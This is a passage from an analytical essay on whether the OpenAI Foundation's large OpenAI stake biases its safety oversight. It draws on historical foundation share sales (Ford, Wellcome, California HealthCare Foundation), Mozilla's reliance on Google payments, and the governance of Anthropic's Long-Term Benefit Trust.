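Fried and Reiter believe that OpenAI still runs the same risk of recklessness, even though the Foundation's holding has grown from about 2 percent to 26 percent. They worry that investors can't replace the Foundation's directors, and selling shares would not change that. A defender of the stake could argue that its $260 billion value gives the Foundation a good reason not to be reckless.

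### What the warrant would do after a sale

The Foundation might be able to sell its ordinary shares and keep the warrant. Suppose the warrant covers two-fifths as many shares as the Foundation owns, as guessed earlier, and the share price rises to twenty times its starting level. The warrant would then be worth a fifth as much as the ordinary shares it had sold. The Foundation could therefore sell and still benefit if OpenAI did extremely well, which weakens the growth argument for keeping the shares.

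If the Foundation sold all its shares but kept the warrant, its financial interest in OpenAI would be much smaller but would favor risk-taking, which would be awkward for safety. The ordinary shares partly offset the warrant's reward for risk. Any plan to sell the shares should therefore deal with the warrant too.

### How much of one company should a charity own?

Economists have a standard formula for how much of its wealth an investor should put into a risky asset:

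part of wealth = excess return / (risk aversion × volatility²)

The excess return is how much more the asset is expected to earn each year than a safe investment such as government bonds. Volatility is the measure of price swings used earlier to value the warrant, and risk aversion is how much the investor dislikes losses. Someone with a risk aversion of 1 would barely accept an even chance of doubling their wealth or losing half of it. With a risk aversion of 2, the most they would risk losing for the same chance of doubling is a third.

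Suppose OpenAI's shares are expected to earn 10 percent a year more than bonds, with a volatility of 60 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, the formula gives 0.10 / (2 × 0.36), or about 14 percent of wealth. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

| Excess return | Risk aversion | Volatility | Part of wealth to hold in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 60% | 14% |
| 10% | 2 | 40% | 31% |
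| 20% | 2 | 60% | 28% |
| 10% | 1 | 60% | 28% |
| 30% | 1 | 60% | 83% |

The Foundation would have to expect an excess return of 72 percent a year to justify keeping everything in OpenAI, assuming a risk aversion of 2 and a volatility of 60 percent. By the same formula, an investor with the same risk aversion should put about 98 percent of their wealth into a broad stock market fund with an excess return of 5 percent and a volatility of 16 percent. The fund is less volatile because the ups and downs of its many companies partly cancel out.

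Volatility counts so heavily in the formula because a loss hurts growth more than an equal gain helps it. A share that falls 50 percent and then rises 50 percent ends up 25 percent below where it began. If bonds earn 4 percent, the OpenAI shares in the first row earn 14 percent a year on average, and after ten years they are worth about four times as much on average. But a few enormous successes account for that average. In the standard model of share prices, the shares have an even chance of having lost a third of their value or more by then.

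A charity could reasonably be less averse to risk than a family saving for retirement. If its second $100 billion would do nearly as much good as its first, it should care mostly about the average outcome. This is plausible for a small donor in a large field, since other donors will pay for the best projects if its investments fail. It is much less plausible for the largest charity in the United States, which would use up its best opportunities sooner. The formula also assumes that the investor can buy and sell freely, so it is a better guide to what the Foundation should hold in ten years than to what it should do next month.

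Fourteen percent of $270 billion is about $38 billion, or 3 percent of OpenAI. To reduce its stake to that size, the Foundation would have to sell about $230 billion of shares, which would take between four and five years if it sold 1 percent of the company each quarter.

A smaller stake would also reduce the bias in the Foundation's safety decisions. The director in the earlier example counts each dollar the endowment loses as an extra $100 of harm. With the present stake, that director would support a costly delay only if it cut the risk of disaster by at least 0.94 percentage points. With a 3 percent stake, the threshold would fall to 0.19 points, much closer to the 0.05 that the mission requires.

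### Selling faster and giving faster

Some critics want the Foundation to give away much more of its money soon. The pledge of $25 billion has no deadline, as Beaty reported. The critics' argument covers three possible futures:

- OpenAI keeps growing steadily. If its shares rose 15 percent a year, the Foundation could give away 5 percent of its wealth annually and the rest would still grow by about 9 percent.
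- OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world. The Foundation would be immensely rich, but it would have missed the chance to help society prepare.
- OpenAI's valuation collapses. The Foundation would then wish it had sold and spent earlier.

Faster giving looks better in all three cases, though the first is less clear than the critics suggest. If the shares will grow a hundredfold in six years, waiting turns a $100 grant into $10,000, and many recipients would rather wait. But whether they should wait depends on the work they do. Money for curing Alzheimer's disease may be nearly as useful in 2032, while research on controlling dangerous AI models will be of little use if it comes after the models.

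Giving away billions well is also difficult. Jacob Trefethen, the Foundation's head of life sciences, had overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants in his previous job, according to Taylor. A 5 percent payout would be more than 25 times that amount every year. A new organization that grew that fast could waste a lot of money, so it would be reasonable for the Foundation to take several years to reach a 5 percent payout.

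The Foundation could, however, seek growth and wait for good projects without keeping its money in OpenAI. It could sell shares now, invest the proceeds broadly and give the money away when it was ready. It would give up some growth if OpenAI did exceptionally well, but it could pay its grants after a crash, and less of its endowment would depend on the Safety and Security Committee's decision about each release.

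## What happened to foundations that sold the company that made them rich?

Several of the world's largest charities once had nearly all their wealth in one company, as the OpenAI Foundation does now, and later sold their shares. The Ford Foundation and Britain's Wellcome Trust sold mainly to diversify. Other American foundations sold because Congress changed the tax law in 1969. In the 1990s, California made a nonprofit health insurer hand its wealth to charity, and the charity that received the insurer's shares sold them all within five years.

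None of these foundations had the job of deciding whether the company's products were safe, so their history is a better guide to how a foundation can sell its shares than to whether selling makes it a better overseer.

### The Ford Foundation

In the 1930s the United States taxed the largest estates at 70 percent, and Henry Ford feared that his heirs would have to sell Ford Motor Company to pay the tax. According to *Control Stock* (Abrahamson 2020), Ford's lawyer solved this by creating the Ford Foundation in 1936. Ford and his son Edsel left it 95 percent of the company's shares. The family kept the other 5 percent, which carried all the votes, and saved an estimated $321 million in inheritance tax. Until Ford died in 1947, the foundation gave away only about $1 million a year.

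The foundation wanted to diversify, but shares without votes were hard to sell. The New York Stock Exchange would not list them, according to Time's *Ford Stock for Sale*, and the family would probably lose control of the company if the buyers got votes. Time's *The Ford Family Sells* reported that the family eventually accepted a plan to give new investors 60 percent of the votes. The article quoted a family spokesman explaining why they had not tried to limit the new shares' rights: "When you have strings on it, you fool no one at all."

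The Ford Foundation's shares went on sale on 18 January 1956 at $64.50 each, according to Ford's *Stock Quote*. The foundation sold about 10.2 million of them for more than $650 million. *Financial History* (2017) reports that it wanted to spread the shares among as many people as possible, which also made it less likely that one new owner would take the family's place. When *Time* later reported a plan to sell 2 million more, the foundation still had 36 million shares, worth about $2 billion. It had none left by the mid-1970s.

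By selling its shares in Ford Motor Company, the Ford Foundation gave up any later growth in those shares and gained an endowment that no longer depended on one carmaker. It lost no control over the company, because the shares had never given it any.

The Ford Foundation acted independently of the company before it had finished selling its shares. In the 1960s, while it still owned a large block of Ford stock, it paid for voter registration in heavily Black neighborhoods of Cleveland during a close race for mayor. It also gave grants to former aides of Senator Robert Kennedy. Both decisions angered members of Congress, according to Troyer in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*. Neither obviously helped Ford sell cars. But choosing grants that the company's managers might dislike is easier than ordering the company to give up a product, which the foundation had no power to do.

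### The Wellcome Trust

Sir Henry Wellcome, who died in 1936, left all the shares in his drug company to a charity for medical research. By the 1980s its trustees were increasingly worried about having all their investments in one company, according to The Independent. They listed the company on the stock market in February 1986 and sold some of the shares. An archive entry for Lilja (1997), in *The Art of The Deal*, records two more sales, in 1992 and 1995.

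The trustees needed the High Court's permission for the 1992 sale. In May the court allowed the trust to reduce its stake from 73.6 percent to 25 percent by selling up to 417 million shares, as The Pharma Letter's *Wellcome Sell-Off Sanctioned* (1992) reported. The trust sold fewer than that and kept about 40 percent, enough to greatly influence any takeover. In 1995 it sold to the rival drugmaker Glaxo, which bought the whole company. On its own timeline, Wellcome dates its life as an independent foundation from that year.

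The Independent put the trust's income at about £220 million a year before the Glaxo deal. The merger left the trust with 4.7 percent of Glaxo Wellcome, too little to control the new company. By 1999 the trust was spending £400 million a year and had assets of £12 billion, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest medical charity*. Its investments were worth about £37 billion by 2024, roughly three times as much as in 1999, even after 25 years of grants. The trust grew after selling, though nobody can know how it would have done if it had kept the old company.

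Glaxo was paying for control of a whole company as well as for its shares. Buyers usually pay more per share for control, but the OpenAI Foundation could not get that premium without giving up its power to appoint directors.

### Why Congress made foundations sell

Hundreds of business owners copied Ford's plan over the next three decades. In 1960 Business Week wrote that the real motive behind most private foundations was to keep control of wealth while giving it away. Congress asked the Treasury to investigate.

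The Treasury Department (1965) surveyed about 1,300 foundations. Of these, 109 owned at least a fifth of some class of a company's stock, and 40 owned all of it. The Treasury concluded that most foundations behaved properly, but it found serious problems in a minority:

- **Private benefit.** A foundation's insiders could use its company to give jobs to relatives or favors to friends, and regulators could hardly check every transaction.
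- **Delay.** One department store had almost $4 million in accumulated profits and made more in each of the next three years, but paid its foundation nothing.
- **Losses.** One foundation kept a printing business going through five years of losses, at charity's expense.
- **Unfair competition.** Foundations could put untaxed money into their businesses, while rivals had to expand with what was left after tax.
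- **Distraction.** One foundation controlled 26 companies, including a newspaper, several banks and three large hotels. The Treasury feared that running such businesses would leave its directors little time for charity.

Troyer, who helped draft the Treasury's report, thinks the strongest evidence was how little the businesses paid the foundations. Of 213 holdings of at least 20 percent, almost half produced no income in the year surveyed, and the shares generally didn't gain enough value to make up for it. That part of the case applies poorly to the OpenAI Foundation, because its shares have roughly doubled in price in a year.

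The worry about distraction fits much better. When Congress limited foundations' business holdings in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, its tax staff explained that managers might become "so interested in making a success of the business, or in meeting competition" that they neglected their charitable work. Critics of the OpenAI Foundation fear something similar. But Congress was concerned that foundations would neglect giving money away, and it did not discuss what would happen if a foundation also had to protect the public from its company.

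The law gave foundations as long as 35 years to reduce large holdings to below 20 percent, but many moved faster. The Amon G. Carter Foundation in Texas sold its newspaper and broadcasting business for $115 million, then a record for media properties. The Kresge Foundation, whose money came from a chain of stores, swapped some of its shares for Ford shares owned by the Ford Foundation. The swap made both foundations a little less dependent on one company, and neither had to find a cash buyer. Kresge owned only 16.6 percent of its company by then, so the law was probably not its only reason for selling. Foundations whose companies' shares were easy to trade didn't need 35 years to sell.

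A commission of foundation supporters had warned that the limit would discourage new foundations, because two-fifths of all gifts to foundations had been blocks of shares large enough to help control a company. Abrahamson says the prediction was wrong. The number of new foundations rose in the late 1980s and soared in the 1990s, though he attributes this mostly to the growing fortunes of the rich.

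Congress left public charities out of the limit. Troyer explains that independent board members and donors could keep watch over a typical public charity, while a private foundation often answered only to the family that set it up. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, but it received almost no donations in 2024 and shares most of its directors with the company, so Congress's reason for exempting public charities applies only weakly to it.

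The Treasury's proposal also covered only businesses unrelated to a foundation's charitable work. OpenAI could reasonably say that its business is closely related to the Foundation's mission. A defender of the stake could then argue that the 1969 law was never aimed at charities like the Foundation.

### The California health insurers

A case much closer to OpenAI's arose in California in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers began becoming for-profit companies. State law required the wealth they had built up to go to a charity with a similar purpose. The USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *Health Philanthropy* counts more than 20 foundations created this way in California, with a combined total of over $7 billion.

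The largest case was Blue Cross of California. In 1993 it moved about 90 percent of its assets into WellPoint, a for-profit subsidiary. State regulators first approved this without requiring any payment to charity, then changed their minds. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) describes what followed. Blue Cross offered $100 million to a foundation, and the regulators refused. They hired independent consultants to value the company and advise on governing the new charities. Blue Cross eventually gave up all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion.

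Consumers Union, a consumer group, had asked for public hearings and an independent foundation, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Charity Plan* (1994). The final agreement created two charities:

- The California HealthCare Foundation received about 80 percent of WellPoint's shares in May 1996. It had to sell them, pass on 80 percent of the proceeds and keep the rest.
- The California Endowment received the money from those sales and became the larger of the two. Executive search firms helped choose its board.

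Regulators also made the Endowment give away $150 million in its first year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *CEO's Departure Caps Period of Transition for California Endowment*. That is almost four times what the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025, although the Endowment had about a fiftieth as much wealth.

The table tracks the WellPoint shares. It draws on the company agreements, the Los Angeles Times' *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock* (1998) and the accounts in the California HealthCare Foundation's *Health Care in California*.

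| Date | The foundation's WellPoint shares | Approximate price per share |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | Receives 80.4% of the company | |
| June 1997 | Owns 43% | |
| April 1998 | Plans to sell 7 million shares, leaving 33% | $67 |
| Year to February 2000 | Sells 13.5 million shares for $1.07 billion | $79 |
| Year to February 2001 | Sells its last 4.4 million shares for $438 million | $99 |

The published deadlines limited how many shares the California HealthCare Foundation could vote freely. Its *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) allowed up to 50 percent of WellPoint's shares until May 1999, up to 20 percent for the next two years, and a smaller percentage after that. The foundation had to place any shares above the limit with a separate trustee, who voted for the board's official candidates and generally voted as the other shareholders did on everything else. The foundation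 kept the dividends and could order a sale at any time.

The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, not the state, required these voting limits because it wanted WellPoint to be independent of the foundation. The association owned the Blue Cross name, and the foundation accepted the limits partly because losing the name would have hurt WellPoint's share price. In the agreement, the foundation said it wanted its investment "to be as valuable as possible so long as such investment is maintained". This is unusually direct evidence of how owning shares can influence a charity. The foundation's purpose was to make health care more affordable, but it gave up votes at a health insurer partly to protect the value of its shares.

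The foundation also had to sell on the company's terms. The California HealthCare Foundation's *Amended and Restated Registration Rights Agreement* (1997) let the foundation demand one public offering a year, worth at least $75 million. WellPoint could buy the shares itself first, at their recent average price, or delay the offering if it was already preparing to raise money of its own.

The foundation still had a financial tie to the company after selling every share, because it had promised to cover certain tax bills if the authorities later ruled that the conversion was taxable. To back this promise, it had to keep a net worth of at least $400 million for six years. Anyone designing a similar exit for the OpenAI Foundation would need to check for such promises as well as remaining shares.

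Colorado avoided the problem of selling shares by having the buyer pay cash. When the insurer Anthem took over the state's Blue Cross plan in 1999, it put $155 million into a new foundation. But a cash sale can still leave a charity with too little if the price is too low. WellPoint had earlier offered $266 million for the same plan. WellPoint withdrew when the plan would not say whether it would honor its agreement to pay Anthem penalties for choosing another buyer.

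### Why California treated OpenAI differently

In 2025 California let the OpenAI Foundation keep its shares, its control of the company and a board nearly identical to the company's. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the earlier agreements deliberately avoided this kind of entanglement. Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, served on a commission that advised OpenAI that year. The commission called for a clearer separation between the charity's mission and the company's commercial needs.

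California wanted money from Blue Cross for health care, and it didn't need the new charities to supervise WellPoint. But many of OpenAI's critics wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge because they feared what the company might do without it. If California had applied the whole Blue Cross agreement to OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation would have had a safer endowment and an independent board, but no committee able to halt a release.

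State regulators also had long-established powers over health insurers, so the public lost less protection when a charity gave up an insurer than it might if the OpenAI Foundation gave up control of OpenAI.

### Speed, price and control

| | Ford Foundation | Wellcome Trust | California HealthCare Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to sell | Nearly 20 years | 9 years, keeping a small stake in Glaxo Wellcome | Less than 5 years |
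| Power over the company before selling | None | Majority owner | Majority owner, with limits on its votes |
| Who controlled the company afterward | The family and public shareholders | Glaxo's shareholders | Public shareholders |

The California HealthCare Foundation sold fastest, probably because it had agreed from the start to sell. In the year to February 2000 it sold nearly a fifth of WellPoint. The OpenAI Foundation would have to sell almost its whole stake in a year to match that. But the WellPoint sales brought in about $1 billion, while a fifth of OpenAI would be worth about $250 billion at its latest valuation. The California case shows that a foundation can sell quickly through large public offerings, but it is little evidence of whether investors could absorb that much OpenAI stock.

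WellPoint's share price rose by almost half between the 1998 sale and the last one. The charity's steady selling evidently did not ruin the price, though the price might have risen further without it. If the 1998 sale went as planned, diversifying early meant giving up about $225 million that the charity would have earned by holding those 7 million shares until the final year. It could not have known the price would rise, and the shares could just as easily have fallen.

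The Wellcome Trust lost control of its company by selling shares, as usually happens when a foundation whose votes come from its shares diversifies. The Ford Foundation had shares without control, and the other two ended up with neither shares nor control. None of these sales tested the arrangement the OpenAI Foundation would have after a sale, because it would keep control through its Class N stock.

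### Would selling have changed decisions about products?

Before it sold the drug company Wellcome, the Wellcome Trust had both the power and a reason to question what the company did. In the late 1980s Wellcome sold AZT, then the only approved drug for treating HIV, at a price many patients could not afford. In September 1989, after protests by AIDS activists, its American subsidiary cut the price by 20 percent. The trust, a medical charity, owned about three-quarters of the company at the time, and a high price for AZT made its shares more valuable. If the trustees' papers showed whether they discussed the price, and what they said about the trust's income, those papers would be better evidence about the OpenAI Foundation than anything known about the share sales.

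Even that comparison would be imperfect. The trustees could have cut a drug's price and still sold it, while a halt can keep a model off the market. People with HIV were also asking for more of the company's product, whereas the Safety and Security Committee may have to block one that customers want.

A foundation that sells its shares usually stops being responsible for the company too. After 1995 the Wellcome Trust no longer had a reason to protect the profits of the drug company that had funded it, or the power to direct that company. If the trust became more independent, the effect would therefore show up in its research grants, not in safer or cheaper drugs. To learn whether selling makes an overseer stricter, researchers would need a foundation that sold its shares, kept its veto over the company, and had to use that veto both before and after the sale.

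## Does income from a business partner create the same dependence as shares? The case of Mozilla

A charity can depend on a company without owning any of its shares. The Mozilla Foundation is a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, and its subsidiary makes the Firefox web browser. Most of the subsidiary's income comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. When the US government tried to ban such payments because they helped Google keep an illegal monopoly, Mozilla asked the court to exempt Firefox.

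Mozilla's dependence is more urgent than the OpenAI Foundation's, because Mozilla might have to give up its browser if it lost Google's money. It is also harder to escape, because Mozilla has no large block of shares to sell. But Mozilla's dependence puts the public at less risk, since nobody relies on Mozilla to decide whether Google's products are safe.

### How the money reaches Mozilla

Software developers led by former engineers of Netscape, an early browser company, set up the Mozilla Foundation in 2003. It launched Firefox the next year as an alternative to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. In 2005 it created the Mozilla Corporation, which it owns entirely, to run the business. Firefox brings in about 90 percent of the corporation's revenue, according to Mozilla's (2025) brief in the Google case.

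When someone searches from Firefox, the browser sends the query to the default search engine. If that is Google, Google shows advertisements beside the results and shares the revenue with Mozilla. Mozilla therefore earns more when more people search with Google from Firefox. In 2006 Google provided 85 percent of the corporation's $66.8 million in revenue, according to the encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation*.

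Mozilla's accounts list payments from search engines as royalties. The table combines the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014* with later audited accounts. Net assets are what Mozilla owns minus what it owes.

| Year | Royalties | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $306 million | $255 million |
| 2014 | $323 million | $267 million |
| 2021 | $528 million | $1,054 million |
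| 2022 | $510 million | $1,198 million |
| 2023 | $495 million | $1,336 million |

In 2023, royalties made up 88 percent of Mozilla's combined income from royalties, subscriptions and advertising, according to the Mozilla Foundation's figures. Google clearly paid most of these royalties, and other search engines paid some. Mozilla told the court that it would lose about 85 percent of its American revenue without Google's payments.

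The charity also depends on this business for its own programs. Mozilla reported that in 2023 the foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the corporation and other Mozilla entities, compared with $7.8 million in donations and grants.

### Mozilla's testimony

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search. Google had paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to make it the default search engine, under contracts Mehta found to be exclusive. Belfiore (2026), in *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil*, puts these payments at more than $26 billion a year. Mozilla's total royalties in 2023 would be less than 2 percent of that.

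The Justice Department and a group of states asked Mehta to ban the payments for ten years. On 2 May 2025 Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that the ban would be an "existential threat" to Mozilla. Mehta had already written in January that Firefox depended on Google's payments "for its very survival".

The government suggested that another search engine could pay instead. Mozilla replied that it had tried this. In 2014 it made Yahoo the default in the United States to encourage competition, although it still considered Google the best search engine. Users complained, then switched to other search engines, and eventually some left Firefox. Mozilla returned to Google in 2017, and its search traffic and revenue recovered.

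After the 2024 ruling, Mozilla spent five months studying the effects of switching to Microsoft's Bing, and projected a sharp fall in revenue. It expected the actual loss to be even larger, because Microsoft would have little reason to pay well if Google could no longer bid against it.

Mozilla's argument from its mission concerns Gecko, Firefox's browser engine, which turns a website's code into the page a user sees. Apple and Google own the other two major engines, and Mozilla argued that they would gain more control over the web's technical standards if Gecko disappeared. In a statement on the day of Muhlheim's testimony, Mozilla warned of "trading one monopoly for another".

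Mozilla asked for an exemption from the ban for browser makers that don't also make phones or operating systems. These companies accounted for 2.3 percent of Google's American search traffic. The government's own economist estimated that including them would move 0.6 percent of Google's market share to rivals. This is a good argument for the exemption, because the ban would have cost Mozilla most of its American income and done little for competition in search.

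### The remedy and the appeal

In September 2025 Mehta refused to ban the payments. The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) prohibits exclusive deals and allows Google to pay browser makers only if they can choose a different default every year. Mehta also refused to make Google sell its browser, Chrome. The restrictions last six years, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026).

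One of Mehta's main reasons was harm to the companies that receive the money. Mozilla's *Defending an open web* points out that he cited Mozilla's testimony. He also worried that browser makers might keep Google as the default without being paid, which would save Google billions of dollars and leave its rivals no better off.

The government has appealed against the refusal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that a court must first find a remedy that restores competition, and may consider hardship to others only when choosing between remedies that work. It relies on a 1961 case about the chemical company du Pont, in which the Supreme Court held that losses to innocent shareholders could not justify an ineffective remedy. Mehta had acknowledged that a payment ban "could help restore competition". The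 government says the law does not let him forgo that benefit so that other companies can "share monopoly rents".

Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, so the court had not ruled by early December. If the government wins, the question will go back to the trial court, and Mozilla will not necessarily lose the money at once.

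The case suggests how the OpenAI Foundation's stake could weaken outside oversight. Mehta was more lenient with Google partly because a stricter order would have hurt organizations that depend on its money. A judge or regulator might similarly hesitate to penalize OpenAI severely if doing so would also shrink the country's largest charity and its budget for medical research.

### Principle or self-interest?

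Several critics think Mehta left the main problem in place. Tech Policy Press's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* objects that his order does little about the payments at the center of the case, and Eugene Kimmelman makes the same complaint. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for competition, asked the appeals court to ban the payments. The search engine DuckDuckGo also filed a brief supporting the government.

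These critics mostly attack the court's decision, but their argument is awkward for Mozilla, which campaigns against concentrated power on the web yet went to court to protect the income it gets from a monopolist. It was also on the opposite side from DuckDuckGo, a small company that shares its concern for privacy.

Mozilla argues in its defense that Firefox cannot compete with Google's browser without money. That may well be right, but Mozilla would have reason to argue this even if it cared only about its income. The exemption it sought in 2025 is more informative, because it would have let the court ban Google's much larger payments to Apple and Samsung. An organization trying to please Google would be unlikely to propose such an exemption.

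By August 2026 Mozilla's position was closer to Google's. MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026) reports that Mozilla asked the appeals court to uphold the refusal of a ban, arguing that Mehta's remedies had "effectively redressed the competitive effects of Google's conduct". If the court agrees, Google can keep paying Apple too. An innocent explanation is that defending the existing order was the simplest way for Mozilla to keep its own income, and Mozilla said it was not taking a side in the wider case. Still, it went from asking for an exception to defending an order that left all the payments in place.

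Mehta found that Apple's share of Google's search revenue discouraged Apple from starting its own search engine. This is the best evidence in the case that such payments change decisions. Apple could easily have survived without the money, so the finding suggests that the OpenAI Foundation's ability to survive a large loss would not by itself protect its judgment.

### Decisions that went against Google

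Google earns most of its money from advertising, and Mozilla has made some of that business harder. Firefox blocks known trackers, hidden tools that record what people do online. It also keeps each website's cookies separate, so companies cannot use them to follow people from site to site. When Apple introduced its own protections, it publicly thanked Mozilla for inspiring them. Mozilla and Google have nevertheless kept renewing their agreement since 2017.

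Blocking trackers is only a partial test of Mozilla's independence, because it doesn't much threaten the income the two companies share. A search ad can be based on the words a person has just typed, without a record of the other sites they have visited, so Mozilla can block trackers and still be paid when its users search.

The switch to Yahoo was a harder test because it directly took searches away from Google. But Yahoo also paid for the position, so Mozilla changed its main customer without giving up the income.

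More recently, Firefox added Startpage as a built-in search option in five European countries (Rijo, 2026, *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*). Adding an option costs Google much less than losing its place as the default would.

On this record, Mozilla has been willing to oppose Google on privacy but much more protective of its payments from Google. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could similarly order cheap safety measures readily but hesitate over an expensive halt. In that case, a history of strict decisions would be weak evidence of how they would decide on a halt.

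### Attempts to earn money elsewhere

Mozilla has tried to reduce its dependence by selling subscriptions and advertising. Revenue from these fell 14 percent, from $75.7 million in 2022 to $64.8 million in 2023. In a strategy published in November 2025, Mozilla (2025) still listed "revenue diversification beyond search" as a goal.

Mozilla's principles make this harder, because the most profitable online advertising often relies on detailed data about individuals, which Mozilla has promised to limit. The government cited another independent browser company as an example of how to earn more from advertising, and Mozilla replied that the company did not have Mozilla's reputation for protecting privacy. Mozilla also said it would need Google's money to build a large enough advertising business.

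Mozilla is still trying new products. In October 2026 it introduced a version of Firefox for organizations, described in Mozilla's *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise*. It also planned a paid email service for 2026, named after its email program, Thunderbird, which Mozilla says relies heavily on donations. Both products are too new to judge.

Firefox has a little over 200 million monthly users, so Mozilla's 2023 royalties come to about $2.50 per user. To replace that income with a $5 monthly subscription, Mozilla would need roughly 8 million subscribers, or 4 percent of its users, before counting the cost of providing the service. That is a small share, but most people are used to paying nothing for a browser.

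A more popular Firefox would not solve the problem either. *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that Firefox's share of desktop browsing rose from 4.26 percent to 5.64 percent in the year to November 2026. More users mean more searches, which should bring Mozilla more money but leave it just as dependent on Google.

### Which dependence is easier to escape?

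| | Mozilla | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the dependence | Regular payments from Google | The value of its OpenAI shares |
| Power over the company | None | Appoints its directors and can halt releases |
| What the company could do in response to an unwelcome decision | Decline to renew the payments | Cannot take the shares back |
| Likely effect of losing the money | May have to stop making its browser | Fewer grants in the future |
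| Way out | Earn as much elsewhere, or shrink | Sell the shares |

Mozilla is in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors, who could lose a customer by being strict. Google doesn't need to threaten Mozilla, because both know that their agreement will come up for renewal. The OpenAI Foundation's position is different because its shares don't need to be renewed.

The OpenAI Foundation could end its dependence much more easily than Mozilla could. Mozilla has about $1.4 billion in reserves and plans to spend about $650 million in 2026, according to its annual report. At that rate, the reserves would last roughly two years. To cover the same spending by drawing 5 percent a year from investments, Mozilla would need $13 billion, more than nine times what it has. The OpenAI Foundation could raise that much by selling about a twentieth of its stake at OpenAI's latest valuation, if it could find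 buyers.

Mozilla has one advantage because Google paid it in cash. Its savings would survive a collapse in Google's share price, while a collapse at OpenAI would destroy most of the Foundation's wealth. If the Foundation's shares were replaced with cash, a single payment would leave it with money that OpenAI could not take away, but yearly payments would give the company's managers a chance to stop paying after a halt they disliked.

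## Does an overseer without a financial stake do better? Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, is overseen by a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects some of its directors but has no financial stake in the company. There is little evidence that the trust restrains Anthropic better than the OpenAI Foundation restrains OpenAI, as it should if a financial stake is what most weakens an overseer. The trust has less power over releases than the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and there is no public record of it overruling Anthropic's managers.

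### How the trust works

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, calls the trustees "financially disinterested". The trust owns a single share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. The share pays nothing and the trustees cannot sell it, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Anthropic's board has seven seats:

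- The trust fills three by itself.
- Shareholders fill three in a general vote, in which Anthropic's seven founders have a majority.
- The trust nominates the seventh director, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

Many accounts credit the trust with four of the seven directors, but it can be sure of only three.

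Anthropic (2026) has since announced that its shares began trading on 19 November and that investors paid a total of about $119.5 billion in the public offering and a private sale to business partners such as Google and Nvidia. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus kept the same division of the board, including the extra approval for one seat.

The trust has room for five trustees. They choose new members by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Anthropic picked the first five in 2023, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

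*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four current trustees. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

When Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity in the company. The registration statement is slightly weaker, saying that the arrangements are "designed to minimize" the trustees' exposure to Anthropic's financial performance. Neither statement rules out a fee for their work. A fixed fee would create a much weaker conflict than shares, because it would not rise with the share price.

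### What can the trust stop?

No published document gives the trust the power to halt a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to defer even to the board on such a decision.

The trustees would have to work through the directors. If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees would have to learn about the plan in time. They could urge the board to stop it, but the three directors they freely elect cannot outvote the other four. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trust would need the nominating committee's consent to replace them. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able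 to remove a majority" of the board.

The trust does have a right to advance notice of certain actions. Under the charter in force before the offering, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Notice gives the trustees time to persuade the directors, but no veto.

Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's committee is the safety and risk committee of its board. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected Narasimhan, and loops infers that it had elected Liddell too. KSL does not mention any power for this committee to halt a release by itself.

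### Who can overrule the trust?

The founders own a single share of Class F stock through a jointly owned company. That share has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Issuing new shares cannot dilute it. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as those of the ordinary Class A shares. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

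The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful as founders leave. Until then, the founders can choose three directors and resist changes to a fourth, and they may also be able to bypass the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic has created Class E stock for employees other than the founders. This stock has no economic rights and carries votes only on certain matters, which may include changes to the trust.

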